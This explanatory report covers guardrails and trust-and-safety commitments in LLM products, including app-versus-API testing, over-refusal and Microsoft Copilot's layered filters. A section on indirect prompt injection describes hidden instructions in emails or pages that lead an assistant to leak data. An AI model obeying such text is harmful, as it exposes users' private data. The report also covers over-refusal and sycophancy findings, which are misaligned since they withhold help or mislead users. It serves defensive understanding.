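# Guardrails and trust-and-safety commitments in large language model products: what they are and how they are tested

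## What guardrails and trust-and-safety commitments are

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting, a fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies have put them into chat apps, search engines and office software, where people ask about homework, contracts, medicines, debts and quarrels at home. A **guardrail** is any measure in such a product that limits what the AI system accepts, says or does. **Trust and safety** is the part of a company that writes the rules of use, detects breaches, enforces the rules and handles harm to users. A **commitment** is a company's public statement about how its product will behave or what the company will do to keep it safe.

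Not everyone uses "guardrails" this way. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding large language models*, a research survey, treat it as a colloquial name for safety mechanisms in general. Krantz and Jonker (2025), in *What are AI guardrails?*, an explainer for IBM, use the term to cover policies, technical controls and monitoring. Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, in *Foundation Models as Guardrails*, use it more narrowly for an external layer that checks inputs and outputs while the model runs, and call changes that training makes to the model itself "alignment". The distinction matters because quite different mechanisms can produce the same refusal.

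One is the model's trained behaviour. During training, the developer rewards some kinds of answer and discourages others until the model tends to decline certain requests on its own. This tendency is stored in the model's numerical parameters, so it is present in every product built on the model.

Companies also add controls around the model. One is a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Another is a safety filter, a separate program that labels a message as allowed or not allowed. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a company can update or replace these external controls without retraining the model.

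Both depend on rules and staff. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) describes trust-and-safety work as mainly automatic detection combined with human review, plus slow investigations by experts. Staff can also act on the person rather than the text. *Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* (2024) lists bans, warnings, strikes and throttled use as tools that AI companies could adopt from social platforms.

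A workable definition of "guardrail" has to cover both trained refusals and refusals produced by an added control, because someone testing a product from outside usually cannot tell them apart. It should exclude written policies, which limit nothing until a program or a person acts on them. Under IBM's broad usage, a company could truthfully claim to have guardrails when it has only a policy document.

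### A product, not a bare model

Hardly any member of the public uses a bare model. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, separates first-party deployments, in which the developer offers its own service to the public, from third-party deployments, in which another business builds on the developer's model. Settings can differ between the two. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) examines how models advise people seeking help. The researchers accessed four models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and set its content filter to the minimum to observe the models rather than a provider's product layer. They warn that commercial assistants built on the same models may behave differently.

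Several groups have measured this difference by sending the same prompts to a consumer app and to the matching API (application programming interface, which lets a developer's software send text to a model). *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two versions of ChatGPT. A second model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudo-science, and two research assistants graded every reply. ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times more often in the app than through the API, and the harmful behaviours the graders counted, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, were nearly twice as intense through the API.

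The product layer does not always protect people. With ChatGPT-5, the same team found a smaller gap in the opposite direction, with the app doing somewhat worse. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, also found apps doing worse. They collected 57,000 responses from four chatbots to posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The apps were generally more likely than the APIs to spare the user's feelings when criticism was due. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was an exception on one measure. It took the side of both parties to the same conflict in 82.3% of cases through the API and in 43% through the app.

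Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether copying an app's settings into the API would make their test results match, in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Across seven systems and nine standard tests, the apps scored on average 3.4 percentage points lower in accuracy than the APIs. Adding publicly circulated system prompts barely changed the accuracy gap, and changing the API's other settings mostly had little effect either.

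In all of these comparisons, outsiders cannot confirm that the app and the API run the same saved version of a model, so some of the gap may come from a different model and not from the layers around it. This is a serious problem for a researcher trying to find the cause, but it matters much less to a parent or an employer, because either way the API test did not measure what the user gets.

### Where trust and safety came from

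The phrase "trust and safety" predates chatbots by two decades. Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, trace a prominent early use to 1999, when the auction site eBay announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program" that included escrow services and customer support. "Trust" meant trust among buyers and sellers and between them and eBay, and "safety" meant keeping them safe. In 2002 eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a team that tried to spot fraud before anyone paid.

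Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, gives a less flattering reading of the same history. Using internal and external company documents, Guarna argues that trust and safety also gave eBay a moral justification for central control, because the company could present its monitoring of users as protection. Both accounts can be true, and it seems wise to keep both in mind when reading a company's promises today.

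Social platforms then greatly expanded the job. According to TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, a primer from the field's professional association, teams that had mostly dealt with fraud, spam and other abuse began writing the policies that govern a service and building the tools to enforce them. In the United States, Section 230 helped by holding speakers responsible for their own posts and giving websites the legal certainty to build moderation teams, according to Tech Policy Press' *Learning from the past to shape the future*.

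All of that assumed that the content came from someone other than the company. Tech Coalition's *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, a guide from an industry body, says that earlier platforms distributed content while generative AI platforms create it, which shifts responsibility towards the company. The University of Chicago's *Moderation at the crossroads* notes that a message board checks what people post, whereas an AI tool must check both the user's instructions and its own response. INSEAD Knowledge's *Navigating trust and safety* adds that an answer in the model's words can hide the original sources that readers might have used to judge it.

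A chat is usually private, so bystanders can't report a bad answer as they would a bad public post. The answer also appears within seconds, which leaves no time for a human to review it first. Protection at that moment therefore has to be automatic, and staff can step in only afterwards.

### Three kinds of claim

Companies' commitments come in three kinds, and each needs a different check.

A **behaviour claim** describes what the system does when someone talks to it, for example "the assistant refuses to help plan an attack". It can be tested by making the request, but one refusal proves very little. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two standard tests of bias and safety to ChatGPT and to the matching API, with and without web search, three times under each condition. The 4,812 responses included six refusals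 across four questions, and three of those questions drew a refusal in only one of three runs. They conclude that a guardrail is "functionally useless" if a user can get past it by sending the question again.

That claim is too strong. Six refusals on a bias questionnaire are weak evidence of how firmly ChatGPT declines a dangerous request, and an unreliable guardrail may still stop a person who asks once and gives up. Guardrails do need to be checked, though, and this can take many attempts. If a product complies with a prohibited request one time in twenty, a tester who asks once will see a refusal 95% of the time and may conclude that the guardrail works. If the attempts are independent, the tester needs 59 refusals in a row before the chance of seeing that many from such a product falls below 5%. A proper check also varies the wording, covers the product as well as the API, and records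 the date. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found its behaviour completely reversed.

A **feature claim** describes something the company has built, such as "the app alerts parents when a teenager's chat shows signs of distress". A tester can open a parent's account and a teenager's account, link them, hold a conversation that ought to trigger the alert, and time how long it takes to arrive. A second, harmless conversation can show whether the alert also goes off when nothing is wrong. The tester should also note whether the feature is on by default and which countries have it. Outsiders cannot observe how many families use it. A feature claim can be true even if the feature has almost no effect, for instance because most teenagers never link their accounts.

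A **process claim** is about the company's own conduct, such as "we test every model before release". Nobody can check this by using the product. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists benchmark tests, reviews by mixed teams of specialists, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as common practices among developers. GAO interviewed companies and read their published documents, so the report is good evidence of what companies say they do. For a stronger check, a reviewer, ideally one whose income does not depend on the company, would examine dated test records, confirm that the version tested was the version released, and find out whether any result ever delayed a launch.

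A process claim can pass every check without establishing how the model behaves. A company can test a model, dislike the result and release it anyway. The developers in GAO's report acknowledge that, despite their efforts, their models may give incorrect or biased output and may be vulnerable to attack.

### Misses, false alarms and over-refusal

Suppose someone types, "How many of these sleeping tablets can a person take at once?" The same question could come from a man who fills his mother's pill box and thinks she has had her evening dose twice, or from someone who is thinking of suicide.

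A **miss** occurs when harmful content gets past the guardrail, as when the product gives the person in danger a number and nothing more. A **false alarm** occurs when a filter blocks or flags a harmless message, such as the carer's. **Over-refusal** is the tendency to refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, as when the assistant tells the carer that it cannot discuss the subject. False alarms and over-refusals overlap, but an over-refusal always leaves the carer without his answer, while he may not notice a false alarm if the filter sends his message to a reviewer and the chat continues.

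Nguyen and colleagues note that stricter filtering may reduce harmful output but raise the number of false alarms. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, reports that they miss some hate speech against particular groups and also flag acceptable content. In the tablets example, no filter threshold can separate the two sentences, because they are identical. Telling them apart requires other information, such as what the person wrote ten minutes earlier, the age on the account or the answer to a follow-up question.

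This example bears on a dispute about where safety measures belong. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of their points but argues that some safety measures make sense inside the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or the setting in which people use it. The example of the tablets supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but a request for a nerve agent recipe supports the reply, since almost nobody who asks has an innocent need and context would rarely change the right answer.

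Refusing may not be safe for the person in danger either, because a bare refusal may end the conversation. A better reply might warn against taking more than the prescribed dose, say whom to call if someone already has, and ask who the tablets are for. Whether a system asks such questions seems to depend a good deal on the product. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four models the same account of an injury after a fight, 30 times under each condition. Through the API, none of the 120 responses checked whether the user was safe. In the voice apps, every model checked at least occasionally, while in the text apps the count ranged from none of Grok's 30 responses to 28 of Gemini's. The test used a single story, and the apps and the API ran different model versions, so the figures support only limited conclusions. They do reveal a gap in the vocabulary, because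 a reply that contains nothing harmful and refuses nothing, but never asks the question that mattered, counts as neither a miss nor a false alarm.

### The kinds of evidence

People have checked these claims in seven main ways. Some compare what companies publish with what they promised, which is often the closest an outsider can get to checking a claim about a company's processes. Others run safety filters on examples that people have already labelled harmful or harmless, and count the misses and false alarms. Automated tests send large numbers of prompts to a whole product, and experts try by hand to make its guardrails fail. Researchers and journalists also pose as ordinary users, sometimes as teenagers, which is the most direct way to see whether a promised feature works. AI answers in search engines need separate audits, because the user may never have asked for an AI's opinion. Finally,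 researchers can study usage data and incidents, which come from real users rather than invented ones, but companies hold most of the data, and it is seldom clear from an incident how many similar conversations went well.

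## How guardrails work in search and office assistants

Suppose someone asks a search assistant, "Can I mix bleach and vinegar to clear a drain?" The right answer is no, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. The question is harmless, but a crude filter could misclassify it as a question about poison gas, and a web search might return a cleaning tip that recommends the mixture. The assistant applies several separate guardrails before answering, and each can fail differently.

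Microsoft has described such an arrangement in some detail in two documents. *The new Bing* (Microsoft, 2023) covers the AI chat and summaries that the company added to its search engine in February of that year. A transparency note (Microsoft, 2026) covers the consumer version of Copilot, the company's current assistant. Both are good sources for what Microsoft says it built, but they give no failure rates, so they don't show how well any of it works.

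The design has layers because no single check is reliable. If three filters each miss one harmful message in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one harmful message in a thousand gets past all three. In practice their mistakes probably are related, since filters that learned from similar examples tend to fail on the same unusual wording or neglected language. Each extra layer also blocks more harmless messages, even when it works as intended. If each filter wrongly blocks one harmless message in a hundred, the three can together block almost three in a hundred.

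### Signing in and the first filter

The first check is on who can use the product. In 2023 Microsoft admitted people to the new Bing from a waitlist, so that it could see how they used and misused the product before releasing it more widely. It also required them to sign in with a Microsoft account for the full service. Microsoft said that signing in discourages abuse and lets staff act against accounts that break the rules. By February 2024, it was offering a limited preview to people who had not signed in (Microsoft, 2024).

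Microsoft barred the accounts of children young enough to need a parent's consent under local law, which means under 13 in the United States. The check relies on the birth date in the account, so a ten-year-old can get past it by entering a false year or borrowing a parent's laptop. Copilot now gives teenagers extra protections by default in some of its chat services, though Microsoft acknowledges that these may not stop every harmful response. Covert tests of such protections are covered later in this report.

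Copilot then checks the input by running the new message, the conversation so far and the system prompt through several safety filters, which Microsoft calls classifiers. The earlier conversation gives the filters some of the context that a single question lacks, such as whether the user's last message was about a blocked sink or a neighbour they hate.

A flag does not always lead to a refusal. In 2023 Microsoft listed three possible results: Bing could withhold the generated answer, steer the user to another topic, or send the user to ordinary search results. For the drain question, ordinary search results would be a fairly mild failure, because the user would probably find a warning near the top of the page.

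When Copilot's classifiers detect signs of suicidal intent, the system withdraws from the conversation and gives details of crisis services, such as the 988 lifeline in the United States. This is better than a bare refusal, but the classifiers can make mistakes. They may miss a person who hints at suicide without using the expected words, so that person gets an ordinary answer. They may also flag a novelist who is writing about suicide, who then gets a crisis number instead of help with the chapter.

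Copilot scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material, and Microsoft reports all apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as US law requires. Copilot also scans other uploaded files for signs of illegal activity or malicious code.

In an example from Microsoft, an input filter treats prompts containing the word "gay" as potentially offensive, so the product produces a smaller amount of legitimate material about gay people. A count of blocked slurs would not reveal this problem, because the people affected had asked for something harmless.

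### Instructions, sources and the model's refusal

The model receives the system prompt along with the user's question. In 2023 Microsoft called it the metaprompt and gave the example instruction "communicate in the user's language of choice." Its 2026 example is an instruction not to provide information that could cause physical, emotional or financial harm.

That instruction can be hard to apply. Information about chlorine gas could cause physical harm, but leaving it out of the answer about the drain would be more dangerous. The model has to interpret the instruction in each case, and it may misread it or give too much weight to something else in the conversation. A system prompt changes how likely the model is to give a particular answer, but can't guarantee that the model will give it or withhold it.

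**Grounding** means supplying the model with retrieved sources and instructing it to base its answer on them. In the arrangement Microsoft described in 2023, the model received the top search results along with the prompt, the recent conversation and the metaprompt. Bing ranked those results largely by relevance, quality and credibility, and freshness. Copilot adds a step after a message passes the input filters, in which the system decides whether the message needs web results and which language model should answer it.

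The system can get either choice wrong. If it classifies the drain question as casual chat, the model answers from its training data, without a fresh source. The choice of model matters because Copilot uses models from Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers, which may be trained to refuse different requests. An outside tester who records a refusal from Copilot may not know which model produced it.

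Even when a search assistant has the right pages, grounding can fail because the model misreports them. Microsoft admitted in 2023 that Bing sometimes added information that was in none of its sources, and its early evaluations suggested that this happened more often with calculations, financial data, exact dates and prices. In 2026 Microsoft still warns that Copilot may misrepresent even authoritative pages.

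The model may also accurately repeat a bad source, and grounding does not measure the quality of sources. Microsoft's 2023 definition counts a statement as grounded if the input sources support it. Those sources include search results, Bing's store of fact-checked information and the recent conversation. An answer that recommends mixing bleach and vinegar would be grounded if it came from an unreliable cleaning page. It might also count as grounded if the user had said earlier in the chat that the mixture was safe.

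The model's training affects how it responds. A well-trained model should warn the user about the gas. But a model may refuse because the question resembles a request for a chemical weapon, or answer a dangerous request because the wording looks innocent. Microsoft began testing GPT-4, the OpenAI model in the new Bing, in late summer 2022 without added safeguards, to find out what the model would do by itself. Testing the model first makes sense because testers can rarely tell from the finished product alone whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

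### After the model has answered

An output filter checks the text the model has written. This gives the system a second chance to catch harm, since an innocent question can lead to a harmful answer, but it also adds a risk of false alarms. A correct reply about the drain has to mention a toxic gas, and a filter that reacts to the phrase could remove the warning the user needed.

A product can hold back the whole answer until a filter has checked it, which makes the user wait, or it can show the text immediately and withdraw it if it fails the check. By then, the user may already have read the harmful part.

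Answers that pass the earlier checks appear with links and warnings. Copilot lists its web sources below a grounded answer, or in the transcript of a voice conversation, and tells users that they are talking to an AI system that can make mistakes. These measures leave the last check to the reader rather than blocking anything. They help only if the reader opens the link and checks that the page supports the sentence, which someone dealing with a blocked sink may not do.

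Monitoring continues after the conversation. Users can report bad answers, and Microsoft's operations staff review the feedback. The company may suspend people temporarily or permanently for serious or repeated breaches of its rules. Suspension can stop a persistent abuser whom a filter that judges one message at a time might miss. But reviewing a bad answer afterward doesn't help anyone who has already acted on it. User reports are also skewed, because people report answers that look wrong to them, and a confident false answer about drain cleaner may not look wrong.

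### Limits on long conversations

After the launch, Microsoft added a guardrail that limited the number of turns in a session, where a turn is one user message and one reply. During the preview it had found that very long chats could lead to responses that were repetitive, unhelpful or not in the tone it wanted. It called this problem "conversational drift".

A program could enforce the limit by counting turns, so nobody had to work out why the chats went wrong or build a filter to detect when they did. This made the limit more dependable than a classifier, but also indiscriminate, because it ended a long session of homework help as readily as a conversation that had turned strange. It also couldn't prevent trouble in the first few turns.

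Microsoft's February 2024 account of the product, by then called Copilot in Bing, still included the limit. The 2026 note on Copilot does not mention one, although Microsoft says the note describes only some of its safeguards. The note describes a reminder to take a break after a long continuous conversation. This is much weaker than a limit, since the user can dismiss it and carry on. Long test conversations are the only way to establish how today's models behave after a hundred turns, and therefore whether the difference matters.

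The waitlist seems to have worked here, because Microsoft found the problem while it still controlled how many people had access. By its own account, Microsoft had tested extensively before release, with numerous rounds of red teaming by experts. It also built a partly automated system for measuring failures. Microsoft still didn't find the drift until the preview, which is some evidence that testing before release can't replace a cautious release.

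### How a safety filter reaches a decision

A safety filter usually begins with a written policy that sorts unwanted content into categories. Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* lists hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm as examples of what Azure AI Content Safety, a filter Microsoft offers to other developers, can catch. A typical filter scores content in each category by how likely or how serious a breach is. The company sets a threshold, and a score above it triggers an action.

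If a filter gives the drain question a score of 0.4 for violence, on a scale from 0 to 1, the question passes at a threshold of 0.5 but is flagged at 0.3. The company chooses the threshold based on how many false alarms it will accept in order to catch more harmful messages.

The company also chooses what to do with each score. It might block any message that scores above 0.9, send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a slower check, and let the rest through. These numbers are invented, and neither of Microsoft's accounts of its consumer assistant gives the real ones. An outsider who sees a refusal therefore can't tell whether the message scored far above the threshold or only just reached it. If it only just reached it, a small change to the threshold could reverse the result.

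Research descriptions are often simpler. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of filters that defend against jailbreaks, reduces the decision to "allow" or "block", with a stock refusal replacing the answer when the filter blocks it. It also distinguishes filters by whether they examine single words or fragments, a whole message, or the whole conversation. A filter that reads only one message can't catch a harmful request spread over ten innocent-looking ones. One that reads the whole conversation might, but it has to process far more text each time.

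### Learning from examples or reading the policy

Filters can acquire their rules in two quite different ways, which OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) sets side by side.

In the traditional method, people label thousands of examples safe or unsafe according to a policy, then train the filter to reproduce those labels. The filter learns from the examples and not from the policy, so it picks up whatever the unsafe examples have in common, which may not be what the policy was meant to prohibit. If most of the unsafe examples about household chemicals contain the word "gas", the filter may learn to flag the word. When the company changes the policy, staff have to retrain the filter.

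In the newer method, the filter is a language model that receives the written policy along with each message. It works through the policy in writing, then outputs a verdict. A company that wants to allow questions about cleaning products can edit a paragraph of the policy and apply the new rule the same day. OpenAI released two open models of this kind so that other developers could use their own policies, and suggested that a video game forum might use one to find posts about cheating.

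Staff can also read the filter's reasoning, which helps them understand why it blocked something. However, even reasoning that sounds sensible may not be what produced the verdict.

OpenAI reports that a conventional filter trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than the flexible method. A company with a stable policy and plenty of data therefore has good reason to train a dedicated filter. When a new kind of abuse appears and the company has few examples of it, there is good reason to start with a written policy instead.

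Reading and reasoning also take time. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, timed filters of similar size on the same type of graphics processor. Llama Guard 3, which labels a message without writing out any reasoning, took about 111 milliseconds per query. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning first, took about 4,408 milliseconds, roughly forty times as long, but was clearly more accurate on the researchers' tests.

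The researchers built the third filter, CoLaGuard, themselves. They first trained it to write out its reasoning, then gradually replaced the written steps with six rounds of internal calculation. It took 342 milliseconds and matched GuardReasoner's overall accuracy. But nobody can read the internal steps, which the researchers acknowledge may make biases harder to detect. None of the three filters read a new policy at run time, so the figures measure the time taken by written reasoning. That is a large part of the time OpenAI's method takes, but may not be all of it.

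A delay of more than four seconds for every message would annoy most users. OpenAI's answer, in some areas such as biology and self-harm, is to run a small, fast filter first and pass only the relevant messages to a slow one that reasons about the policy. A rough calculation with the timings from Sai and colleagues shows the appeal. If the fast filter takes 111 milliseconds and passes on 5% of messages to one that takes 4,408, the average delay is

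111 + 0.05 × 4,408 ≈ 331 milliseconds.

The delay varies widely around this average. Of every 100 users, 95 notice almost nothing and five wait about four and a half seconds. A more serious problem is that the slow filter checks only what the fast filter flags, so anything the fast filter misses gets through. The designers therefore have to set the fast filter to flag generously and accept many false alarms at that stage.

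In some cases, OpenAI also runs its slow filter alongside the conversation, so the user sees an answer immediately and the system can intervene later. OpenAI says safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches. The company often starts a new model under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks, which gives testers another reason to record the date of each test.

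### An assistant that reads files and mail

An employee might ask Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, "Summarise this week's emails about the Hartley contract and draft a reply to the supplier." This request involves private correspondence rather than the public web pages involved in the drain question, and it ends with a message to somebody outside the company.

According to Microsoft's product description, Copilot adds relevant material from the employer's mail and files to the request and sends everything to a language model. It then runs further checks on the response, including content classifiers and security, privacy and compliance checks, before showing it in the app.

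The most important guardrail at this point is a traditional permission check. According to Microsoft's security guide, Copilot works with the employee's own permissions, so it can't open a document the employee can't open. No language model is involved in that check, so clever wording won't change the result.

This safeguard depends on file permissions being set correctly. Many organisations have folders that everyone can open because somebody chose the wrong setting years ago. These folders do little damage while nobody knows about them, but an assistant that searches every permitted file may find a salary list in one within seconds. Microsoft offers administrators reports on overly broad access, and its guidance on protecting data describes ways to restrict a site to a named group, but someone still has to correct the permissions.

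**Sensitivity labels** add a finer control. A label such as "Highly Confidential" stays with a file and can apply encryption and usage rights to it. If a label has encrypted a file, the employee needs the right to extract its content, as well as the right to view it, before Copilot can summarise it. An employee may therefore be able to read a contract on screen while Copilot can't summarise it. This is intended, though it can look like a fault.

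**Data-loss rules** limit what the assistant may do with labelled files and with sensitive information in a prompt. Microsoft says that since November 2024 administrators have been able to stop Copilot from processing labelled files and emails. A file covered by such a rule can still appear in the citations, but Copilot does not use its contents. Other rules check the employee's prompt for patterns such as credit card or passport numbers. When a prompt contains one, Copilot either gives no response or answers from internal sources without sending the prompt to a web search, depending on the rule.

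Microsoft's guide to these rules lists several gaps. The rules check text that an employee types into a prompt but not files uploaded with it, so a passport number that may be blocked in a typed prompt is not checked in an attached document. The rules for labelled items cover emails only from January 2025 onwards, don't cover calendar invitations, and protect files only in two of Microsoft's storage services. A change to a rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

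All of this requires work by the customer, who has to apply the labels and create the data-loss rules before either has any effect.

### Instructions hidden in the material

The supplier's emails came from outside the company, and anyone can send an email. In **indirect prompt injection**, an attacker places instructions in material that an assistant will read, and the model treats them as legitimate. The employee has done nothing wrong and may never see the hidden text. The material can be an email, a shared document or a web page, and Microsoft (2025) adds images, audio and video.

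The weakness arises because the model receives the employee's request and the text of the emails as one long sequence. Training and formatting can help it treat one part as a request and the rest as material to summarise, but nothing in the model firmly separates the two. The assistant's ability to follow instructions in ordinary language makes it useful, but also means it may follow instructions written in an email.

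A search assistant that reads a malicious web page may give a misleading answer. An office assistant may also be able to read years of correspondence and send messages. Private data, text written by a stranger and a way to send information out are each manageable alone, but an assistant that combines all three gives the stranger a possible route to the data. According to Microsoft, the two main harms are that the assistant may pass the user's data to the attacker or take an action the user never intended.

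Ordinary permissions offer limited protection because the assistant acts with the employee's own rights and can open any file the employee can. Microsoft points out that the attacker can reach only what the employee can reach. This is a real limit if the employee is a new intern, but it protects much less if the employee runs the personnel department.

The problem now extends beyond offices. The consumer version of Copilot can connect to a user's email, calendar and online storage, and a feature called Cowork can draft and send email. In a 2026 note, Microsoft warns that "malicious hidden instructions" can deceive agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks for the user.

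Microsoft divides its defences into two groups. A **probabilistic** defence makes an attack less likely to succeed. Spotlighting, for example, marks outside text so that the model can more easily distinguish it from the user's request, and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. Another example is Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injection techniques to detect similar ones. A **deterministic** defence rules out a particular result whatever the model does. For example, if the software can't send data to unknown servers, the data won't reach one even when the model follows a hidden instruction to send it.

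The difference matters because attackers can easily send many emails. A filter that stops 99% of malicious emails would be excellent against spam, but it is poor protection for a company's contracts. If an attacker sends 300 emails and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failure may do better.

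Microsoft calls a deterministic test for hidden instructions an open research problem, so deterministic defences concentrate on the consequences of those instructions. Microsoft says that after an outside researcher reported a way of getting data out, it blocked that route and looked for related ones. This is effective against known routes, but it depends on somebody finding each type of route before an attacker uses it. Microsoft's researchers are also working on a more general method called FIDES, which draws on information-flow control, where a system tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go.

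In separate advice to developers, Microsoft recommends assuming that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and designing systems to contain it. That seems right, so tests should measure how many hidden instructions the filter catches and, more importantly, what happens to the data when it misses one.

### Asking before acting

User approval is the remaining safeguard for actions that could do serious damage. Copilot in Outlook can draft the reply to the supplier, but the employee has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft requires a user to start or approve privileged actions in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as well as actions that could change content or send it outside. By early 2024, Copilot in Windows already asked for confirmation before changing a computer's settings.

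Asking the user to confirm an action works well when the user can see what is wrong. An email to an unknown address stands out, as does a paragraph about salaries in a reply about delivery dates, but a slightly altered bank account number does not. People also grow careless when a program asks them the same question many times a day, so even a careful user may soon approve requests without checking them. Microsoft acknowledges that asking for consent makes a product less convenient.

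Assistants that carry out long tasks make this harder. Microsoft says that Cowork users review and approve "sensitive actions", so the system must first identify which actions are sensitive. If it misses one, the user isn't asked to approve it. For an agent that can operate a browser or a desktop, Microsoft adds automatic checks on content and actions, and lets administrators switch the agent off or restrict the websites it can visit. The administrator controls are blunt, but they still work when the agent misunderstands what it is doing.

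Office products also keep records that consumers rarely see. Microsoft stores Copilot prompts and responses in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them, and keeps audit logs for up to 180 days, or longer with some licences. It also lists tools for investigating insider risks and monitoring communications. Employees may reasonably dislike this, because compliance staff can read questions that employees would hesitate to ask a colleague.

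With the same records, an employer can check a vendor's claims much more easily than a member of the public can. An administrator can create a test account, label a dummy file, ask Copilot to summarise it, and check the log to see what the system did. The data-loss rules do not scan files uploaded with a prompt, so the administrator can then upload the same file that way to find out how much this gap matters in that office.

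## What companies have promised, and what audits of their documents found

An administrator can test what Copilot does with a dummy file, but not whether Microsoft's experts reviewed Copilot before its release. The public has to rely on documents for claims like that. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a product. A responsible-AI standard lists what a company's staff must do before a launch, and a transparency report is the company's account of what it did. Some developers also publish a model specification, which describes how the model should behave, and a safety framework, which covers the most severe risks, such as help with building a biological weapon.

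### What the companies' own documents promise

Many of the promises in these documents are process claims. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the first in an annual series the company promised in July 2023, includes many of these. It says product teams must assess, measure and reduce the risks of harm from an application before releasing it, and in-house experts further review high-impact uses. In a 2023 document for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft also described a joint board it set up with OpenAI in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. The board reviewed GPT-4, among others.

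Microsoft's report also contains claims about product features, such as filters that block harmful prompts and labels on AI-generated images. Some of its figures are precise, such as the 99% of employees who had completed a training module on responsible AI by the end of 2023. An auditor could confirm that figure from training records, but it has little bearing on how Copilot answers a question about sleeping tablets.

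The claims about behaviour are vaguer. Microsoft writes that releasing a product in phases lets it "be confident the application is behaving in the intended way". To check that, an outsider would need the test results and a written account of the intended behaviour. Anthropic publishes its model specifications and system prompts. A tester can use a specification to compare a product's answers with what the developer said they should be. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, rates Anthropic's disclosures as the most transparent in the industry.

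The institute also describes what other large developers publish:

- OpenAI issues regular reports on malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted.
- Google DeepMind has extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and models that only its own staff use.
- Meta has published a more detailed safety framework, and its bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, now cover catastrophic risks.

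Nearly all of this concerns the company's own conduct. A bug bounty is an exception, which an outsider can test by reporting a flaw. Outsiders can also test OpenAI's promises for teenagers.

Usage policies are rules for customers, but they are easy to misread as claims about how a chatbot will behave. A rule against using a chatbot to write malware applies to the customer and doesn't establish whether the chatbot will refuse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that all 13 companies it assessed publish the uses they permit and prohibit. This helps customers stay within the rules, but is much less useful to a parent who wants to know what happens when a child breaks them.

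### What companies have promised together

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect model weights (a model's numerical parameters) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated images and sound, publish what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

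The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and it named GPT-4 as one of those existing models. It therefore did not cover Microsoft's new Bing, the best-known AI search product of the time, which used GPT-4. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model.

No official body checks whether the companies keep these promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the scheme had no way to monitor what companies did, and that only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the voluntary commitments in place.

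At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China and Elon Musk's xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. This is firmer than anything in the White House text, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has reached them. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that seven of the 13 companies they examined disclosed such thresholds. The other six included Mistral and xAI, which had both signed in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute has since counted xAI among the companies that have published fuller frameworks.

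The child-safety pledges of April 2024 are narrower. Thorn, a child-protection charity, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit, drew up the Safety by Design principles, and companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI adopted them. The signatories promised to keep child sexual abuse material out of their training data, test whether their models can produce it, and continue to guard against it after release. They also agreed to publish updates on their progress, so the first accounts of compliance are self-reported.

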